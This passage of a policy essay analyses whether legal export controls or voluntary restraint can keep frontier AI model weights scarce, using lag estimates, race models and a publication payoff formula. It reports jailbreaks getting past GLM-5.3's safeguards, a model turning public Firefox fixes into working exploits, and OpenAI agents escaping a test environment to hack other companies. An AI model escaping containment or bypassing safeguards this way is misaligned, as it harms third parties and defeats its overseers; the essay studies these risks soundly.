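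The measured lags already reflect any help that open models have had from distillation. If American developers stopped distillation, open models might fall further behind, but nobody has shown by how much. The three agencies recommend detecting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive, and sharing intelligence between companies. A control on weights would do none of this, nor would it preserve the original model's safeguards, which Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain.

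### Theft

A thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attacker each should be able to stop. The first level is for amateurs, the second for professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third for criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. The fourth is for routine operations by leading state hackers, and the fifth is for the operations those states care about most. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

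Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 corresponds roughly to RAND's third level. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not a state programme that singled it out. A law forbidding Anthropic to export its weights would therefore offer limited protection against a determined foreign intelligence service.

The storage conditions in the 2025 rule, such as staff vetting and isolated machines, would have helped most against criminals and insiders. The limit on data rates, which was meant to keep the weights from leaking within six months, could also have slowed a state. If open models lagged closed ones by four months, a thief who began copying on the day of release would still be copying when an equally capable open model appeared.

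But a slow connection doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a thief could have tried to steal a copy in the United States, where the conditions didn't apply.

### When the delay is long enough

A delay gives people time to put a defence in place, such as fixing vulnerable software or getting DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The safety margin is the length of the delay minus the time it takes to put the defence in place.

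Suppose a closed model is the first that can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use, and the hospitals need six months to install the fixes. If open models match it after nine months, the control gives the hospitals a three-month margin. If open models match it after four months, attackers can use them to find the flaws two months before the hospitals are ready.

| Lag before open models match | Margin if the defence takes two months | Margin if the defence takes six months |
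|---|---|---|
| 2 months, about the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 0 | −4 months |
| 4 months, Epoch AI's general average | 2 months | −2 months |
| 7 months, the longer estimates for cyber skills | 5 months | 1 month |
| 9 months, the middle of the range for private tests | 7 months | 3 months |

Preparing defences a month faster helps as much as lengthening the lag by a month, and it may be easier to arrange. Defenders also gain time if they can use a model before its release. If they had the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 executive order allows the government, a two-month shortfall would shrink to one month.

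Some defences have to work within days. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish fixes to its code shortly before users receive the update. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack the version users still had, and succeeded against all six releases they tested. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

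Firefox and Chrome both ship weekly updates, which the researchers thought might not be fast enough. The months before GLM-5.3 appeared gave Mozilla, which makes Firefox, time to change how it releases fixes for flaws like these. Once the weights were public, protection depended on how quickly each update reached users.

### What the lag means for hosted safeguards

The lag also limits how long a hosted model's safeguards can keep a capability scarce. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model with a new hacking skill, and open models match it six months later. Filters that work from the first day protect the public from that skill for six months. If the filters take two months to get right, that protection lasts only four months. Once open models have caught up, making the filters slightly harder to evade achieves little, because an attacker they block can download an open model instead.

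This has already happened to some extent with cyber skills. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but others have reported similar results for Z.ai's models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests that involved building working attacks, and Ament and colleagues got no refusals from GLM-5.3, though they described the work as a security exercise.

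Developers of hosted models may still have reasons to keep the old filters, which avoid giving attackers direct help and may stop people who would not bother to set up another model. But filters also block legitimate work, so the harm to ordinary users could outweigh the benefit once the same ability is freely available elsewhere. Note 2 of the 2025 rule addressed the legal side of this problem by releasing closed models from control after open ones had matched them.

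Research on safeguards stays useful longer than any one filter, because a developer can apply the same methods to its next model, which may have abilities that no open model has yet. The developer has to renew that advantage with each generation, and it needs the new filters ready by the day of release, since each month of delay would use up a quarter of the time if open models lag four months behind.

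AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Filters against help with biological weapons might stay useful for much longer than filters against hacking, or for less time. A developer deciding where to focus its effort would need separate measurements for each danger.

### Is a few months' delay worth having?

A control may still be useful if open models catch up within months, because a defence usually protects some people before it reaches everyone. The control may therefore have some value even in the several cases where the table's margin is zero or negative, which seem to suggest that it is pointless.

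If the hospitals installed the fixes at a steady rate over six months and attackers had the ability from the start, the average hospital would be exposed for three months. With a lag of four months, two-thirds of the hospitals would be safe before any attacker could use the model, and the rest would finish over the next two months. Average exposure would fall to about ten days, even though the control gave no margin by the stricter calculation. Real hospitals would install the fixes less evenly. The slowest might take years, and attackers could look for them.

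This is the argument for staged diffusion, in which an ability reaches trusted defenders first, then the wider public through a hosted model with safeguards, and finally anyone who downloads open weights. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after the programme began. The number of vulnerabilities overstates what the defenders achieved, because a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found. But an attacker with GLM-5.3 can't use the flaws they fixed in that time against an updated system.

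The benefit may also be smaller than it looks if attackers have other ways to find software bugs. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without these models.

Open developers can also stage a release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws but much too short for the six-month defence in the example.

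### Do controls speed up foreign development?

A control on weights could backfire by pushing foreign developers to catch up sooner. There is little evidence either way, because the United States never enforced its control. Even if it had, leading American developers were already keeping their best weights closed, so the control would have denied Chinese competitors little they could otherwise have had.

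The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so open models were not catching up faster in general. But AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. Distillation, better training methods or a change in what developers chose to publish could explain either result.

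A shortage of chips may slow Chinese developers, but it has not kept them out of the competition. Some Americans doubt that these developers could catch up even if they tried harder. In June 2026, Axios quoted Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, who said that China lacked the advanced chips and vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. Three weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard.

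I find the worry more convincing for cuts to hosted access than for controls on weights. The June 2026 order showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off an American model overnight, which gave them a reason to pay for a model it could not switch off. Such a cut would also make distillation harder, so it might slow foreign developers while sending them customers.

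## Is withholding more stable under law than under voluntary restraint?

A law can stop a developer from publishing its weights even after it has no commercial reason to withhold them, which a voluntary policy usually can't do. The law has this advantage only if it forbids publication and covers every developer with comparable weights. No government has yet enforced a control that does both.

### Races and promises

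The argument that restraint is fragile comes from research on technology races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much teams dislike losing to a successful rival, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

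If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), where µ is the importance of capability relative to safety and e is the enmity between teams. If that fraction is 1 or more, they choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the full precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

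If every team's capability is public, the winner's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. With e = 1, the winner takes half the full precautions if its lead is 0.5, and a tenth if its lead is 0.1. An open model as good as the leader's would eliminate that lead. By this reasoning, publishing weights could also make the companies that stay closed less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that one winner takes everything, and they did not model the publication of weights. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) need to assume only that coming first is worth something. They describe careful development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, have much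 to gain from cooperating, and would all lose heavily if cooperation broke down. Cooperation is also more likely if a company gains little by cutting corners and loses little when a rival does so.

A legal penalty can help with the last two. It reduces what a company gains by releasing its weights while others withhold theirs, and because it also binds rivals, a careful company has less reason to fear being the only one to withhold. Drug companies also profit from speed, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety that any drug company can get away with. They acknowledge that coming first may matter less in AI than they assume, because a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research.

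A developer's promise to withhold its weights raises what economists would call a problem of credible commitment. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best plan today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know that if they build anyway, the government will want to protect them. Similarly, a developer can sincerely promise to withhold its weights while that is profitable, but outsiders have reason to doubt the promise if keeping it would later become expensive.

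The precautions in these models slow a leading developer down and cost it money, whereas keeping its weights closed usually earns it money. Competition is therefore likely to push the leader into hasty releases and weaker filters long before it pushes the leader to publish its weights.

### What two developers have promised

The safety frameworks of two leading developers already include provisions for responding to less careful rivals. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

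Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

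Anthropic once committed to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

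Some of the policy's promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic alone has a model that could, for instance, replace its own research staff, it will delay development and release until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. But it will delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This closely resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader's precautions shrink with its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay until it can.

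Anthropic keeps some protections whatever its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these include filters, access controls and security controls once Anthropic's models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

Neither company's clause mentions publishing weights. A strong open release could still affect both clauses, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and the release could end Anthropic's lead. The companies would probably respond by weakening a closed model's filters or releasing it earlier, while still withholding its weights.

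The companies can also rewrite these documents. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, though some changes were minor. It publishes every change, so outsiders can at least see when it has weakened a promise.

Many employees of AI companies doubt that restraint by one company can last. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

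Yet three weeks later, OpenAI did slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's possible cyber risks, days after Anthropic had said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this hurt its competitive position.

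So companies sometimes show restraint despite competition. But OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to act, because in July it had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A company also gives up much less by pausing to fix its safeguards than by withholding a model indefinitely.

### A model of the choice to publish

The choice to publish weights can be put in a simple formula. Let G be what a developer gains by publishing, such as attention, goodwill and sales of related products. Let R be the revenue from hosted access that it loses, q the chance that a government punishes it, and P the cost of the punishment. The developer publishes if

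G − R − qP > 0

The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Situation | G | R | qP | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer, no law | 3 | 5 | 0 | −2 | Stays closed |
| A rival publishes an equal model, no law | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Publishes |
| A rival publishes an equal model, with a law | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | Stays closed |
| A developer with little hosted revenue, no law | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Publishes |
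| A developer with little hosted revenue, with a law | 3 | 2 | 4 | −3 | Stays closed |

At first, the leading developer keeps its model closed even without a law. Once a rival publishes an equally capable model, few customers will pay much for hosted access, so R falls to 1 and the developer publishes too. A law with an expected penalty of 4 deters it from publishing. But if the law doesn't reach the rival, an equally capable model is already public, and the law only prevents the release of a second one.

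With these numbers, the decision to publish is what game theorists call an assurance game. Each developer is content to stay closed as long as the others do, but a single release can change what is best for all of them. While its rivals stay closed, the leading developer earns 5 by staying closed and 3 by publishing. After an equal rival has published, it earns 1 by staying closed and 3 by publishing. Axios compares the laboratories' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the others do. That may describe the race to build more capable models, but it doesn't describe publication with these payoffs.

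The company most likely to publish its weights first is one that never earned much from hosted access, such as a chip maker or a start-up that can't find customers for its model. A law is most useful against such a company because its weights are not yet available anywhere else.

The model leaves out some reasons why a leader might stay closed even after a rival publishes. Customers also pay for reliability, support and the use of large machines, so R may not fall as far as 1. The first company to publish may also take most of the attention, which would lower G for the next company. Anthropic, for example, kept its weights closed after Moonshot published Kimi K3. In 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b while keeping stronger models closed, which also fits the formula because a developer loses less revenue by giving away a model weaker than the one it sells.

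The January 2025 US rule set qP at zero for publication. It may also have lowered R slightly, because a developer that kept its weights closed had to pay for secure storage or apply for licences to use them abroad. Suppose G is 3 and R is 3.5 for one company, so it stays closed. If compliance costs it 1, R falls to 2.5 and publishing becomes the better choice.

### How large are the penalties?

Section 1760 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) sets the penalties for breaking US export law. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. A civil violation, which needs no proof of intent, carries a fine of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke licences and bar the offender from exporting.

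The fines look small beside the sums at stake. If one unit in the table is worth $100 million, an expected penalty of 4 is $400 million, while a single $1 million fine, even if certain, is only 0.01. A penalty of twice the transaction's value may add little when the developer gives its weights away. The government might instead count each download as a separate violation. Three million downloads, about what gpt-oss-120b had in a month, would then carry a maximum civil penalty of at least $900 billion. No court has had to decide whether that way of counting is right.

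Prison is a stronger deterrent than a fine, because the executives who decide to publish would risk their own freedom. A ban on exporting could also hurt a company that relies on data centres abroad. The ban would do less damage to a company that serves foreign customers from American machines, if BIS is right in its older view that remote use is not an export. A law against publishing frontier weights would probably need penalties linked to the developer's revenue or the model's training cost.

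The June 2026 order is some evidence that legal threats work. Anthropic left Fable 5 online when the government only asked, but took it down within hours once Lutnick's letter threatened penalties. This is only one case, it concerned access to a model rather than publication, and Anthropic is an American company with a great deal to lose.

### Does any existing control meet the conditions?

According to the formula, the expected penalty for publishing must be larger than G − R for every developer with comparable weights, for as long as the ability needs to stay scarce. The government must also be able to find out who published and be willing to punish them.

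Neither US measure forbade publishing model weights. The 2025 rule exempted published weights, and Lutnick's letter left the general exclusion for published technology in place. Read literally, that exclusion might have let Anthropic remove Fable 5 from the order's scope by posting its weights, though a company in its position had no reason to try. China's draft would require a licence to publish, but the government promises to grant most of them automatically.

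The measures also covered too few developers. Lutnick's letter applied to only one company, but Anthropic found that half a dozen existing models could write the same attack code as Fable 5, according to CyberScoop.

The chance that a capability stays scarce falls quickly as more developers acquire it. Suppose ten developers have comparable models, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing in a given year. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If six of them are American and a US law cuts their chance to 0.5 per cent each, the figure rises to 79 per cent. But if each of the four foreign developers has a 50 per cent chance of publishing, the same reduction among the American developers raises the figure only from about 5 per cent to 6.

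Askell and colleagues warn that national regulation may fail because AI companies can relocate fairly easily. An export control on weights has an advantage because it restricts moving existing weights abroad, but a company could still leave them behind and train its next model in another country. Governments can resist relocation in other ways, as China did when it cancelled Meta's purchase of Manus after the start-up had moved to Singapore.

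A leak is harder to trace than open publication by the developer. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on an internet forum. A government can't reliably deter a leak if the person responsible expects to stay anonymous.

Even when the government knows who published a model's weights, punishment can't make them scarce again, so the threat of punishment has to deter publication. That threat may not be credible, because the government might hesitate to cripple a developer that its armed forces or economy depend on. A developer that expects this hesitation has less reason to obey.

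Durability is where legal controls have done worse than one might expect.

| Measure | Type | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 control on weights | Regulation | Four months until BIS announced that it would not enforce it |
| June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter to one company | 18 days |
| Export Control Reform Act | Statute | In force since August 2018 |
| OpenAI's clause on competitors | Company policy | In force from April 2025 to at least September 2026 |

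OpenAI's voluntary clause lasted longer than either of the government's controls. The statute has lasted longest, but mainly because it lets the government choose what to control. Officials could add model weights to the control list and later remove them without amending the statute.

A statute that directly banned publishing certain weights would be harder to undo, because Congress would have to repeal it. But a president can decline to enforce a law. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and extended that instruction several times while the parties negotiated a sale. Companies that kept TikTok running had broken the law, but for the time being the chance of enforcement was close to zero.

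How long a control must last depends on how many developers it covers. If open models from uncovered developers catch up in about four months, the control protects little after that. If it covers everyone, it must last until people have defences against the danger, and any gap in it could make the weights permanently public. A developer that expects the next administration to repeal the law may decide to wait.

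### Could several governments do it together?

The usual answer to incomplete coverage is a multilateral control. The closest precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on civilian goods and technology with military uses. It dates from 1996 and replaced CoCom, a Cold War body whose members could veto each other's exports to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members have no such veto. They agree by consensus on which items to control, but each country writes its own regulations and decides whether to grant a licence.

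The arrangement would be a poor basis for a ban on publishing weights. China, where the strongest open models are developed, is not a member. Russia is a member and could block any addition to its control lists. The lists also exclude technology and software "in the public domain", meaning those available without restrictions on further dissemination, so members would have to change a basic principle of the system before they could use it against publication. American law makes much the same exclusion.

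Wassenaar can also be slow. In 2013, its members agreed to control certain hacking tools. When BIS proposed implementing rules in 2015, security researchers objected that the rules would also restrict their ordinary work of sharing and fixing software flaws. The US government got the other members to agree to changes in 2017. BIS issued an interim final rule in 2021, eight years after the original agreement, and the final rule in 2022. Recent estimates suggest that open models catch up with a closed one in a small fraction of those eight years.

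Smaller groups of countries can move faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement, which requires consensus. In September 2024, BIS imposed its own export controls on some quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, and it waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The United States and its allies could control model weights the same way. This would cover companies such as France's Mistral as well as American ones, but not the Chinese developers who have published the strongest open models.

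A control on publication would therefore need China's agreement, or similar action by China. China's draft already uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as the 2025 US rule, and Chinese officials could restrict publication by refusing the licences they now promise to grant automatically. The United States would first have to change its exclusion for published technology and probably defend the change in court. Each government could easily see whether the other's developers were openly publishing models, but neither could undo a violation, so each would have to trust the other to prevent violations.

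Developers have begun to ask for common rules. OpenAI writes that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough" and calls for shared standards on when to slow down or stop. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism to coordinate national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their rules.

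These proposals mainly concern testing models and controlling the pace of development, not publishing weights. A later plan from OpenAI would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the plan doesn't say where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Governments would have difficulty punishing a company for inadequate safeguards without an agreed test.

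### The case against relying on law

The companies that earn the most from hosted access kept their weights closed before the 2025 rule, throughout the months when BIS wasn't enforcing it, and after its removal. For these companies, the record supports the objection that a law is unnecessary because commercial interest already keeps the leading models closed. But commercial interest doesn't restrain a developer that makes its money in other ways, and a leader's circumstances can change if it runs short of money, gets a new owner or changes its strategy. A law can insure against these cases, even if it changes nothing for most companies in most years.

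The drawbacks of legal controls depend on how narrowly the government writes them. A licence requirement for a few exceptionally dangerous models would affect few developers, but a low compute threshold could stop companies from releasing useful models that pose little danger.

A law could also displace better voluntary practice. Companies may treat the legal minimum as enough, or test their models less thoroughly if a bad result could bring a ban. There is little sign so far that companies are retreating to the legal minimum. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it meets new laws in California and Europe, and kept its older one, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". But these laws are new and fairly mild, so they are a weak test of how companies would behave under strict licensing.

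California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act falls between legal mandate and voluntary restraint. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide much of its content. This discourages companies from quietly breaking their promises but doesn't prevent them from openly changing them, so the Act would not keep a developer withholding model weights once doing so became expensive.

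Legal withholding can concentrate power too. If only a few companies and their government are allowed to hold the most capable models, everyone else depends on their permission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, makes the related argument that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Voluntary withholding has some of the same effect, but it leaves rivals free to publish an alternative. A law that worked perfectly would remove that check. This is another reason for a licensing system to include expiry dates and access for researchers.

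Officials may also enforce the law selectively. Lutnick restricted one company's models but not others with comparable cyber capabilities. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, the former export official who criticised the June order, also complained that the same bureau had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Selective enforcement is unfair and weakens deterrence. If punishment depends more on a company's relations with the administration than on what it publishes, a favoured company may feel free to publish, and a disfavoured one may expect trouble even if it withholds its models.

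The last objection is that openness may make AI safer. Outside researchers can study published weights directly, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies and discoveries could reduce the enmity between teams, which lowers the risk of disaster in their model. But in the same model, risk usually rises with the number of teams and is highest when the leaders are evenly matched. Published weights help more teams compete and bring them closer in capability, so the model doesn't clearly support either openness or withholding.

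If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody else has published, researchers can do much of their safety work under supervised access. If that proves too restrictive, the developer can publish later.
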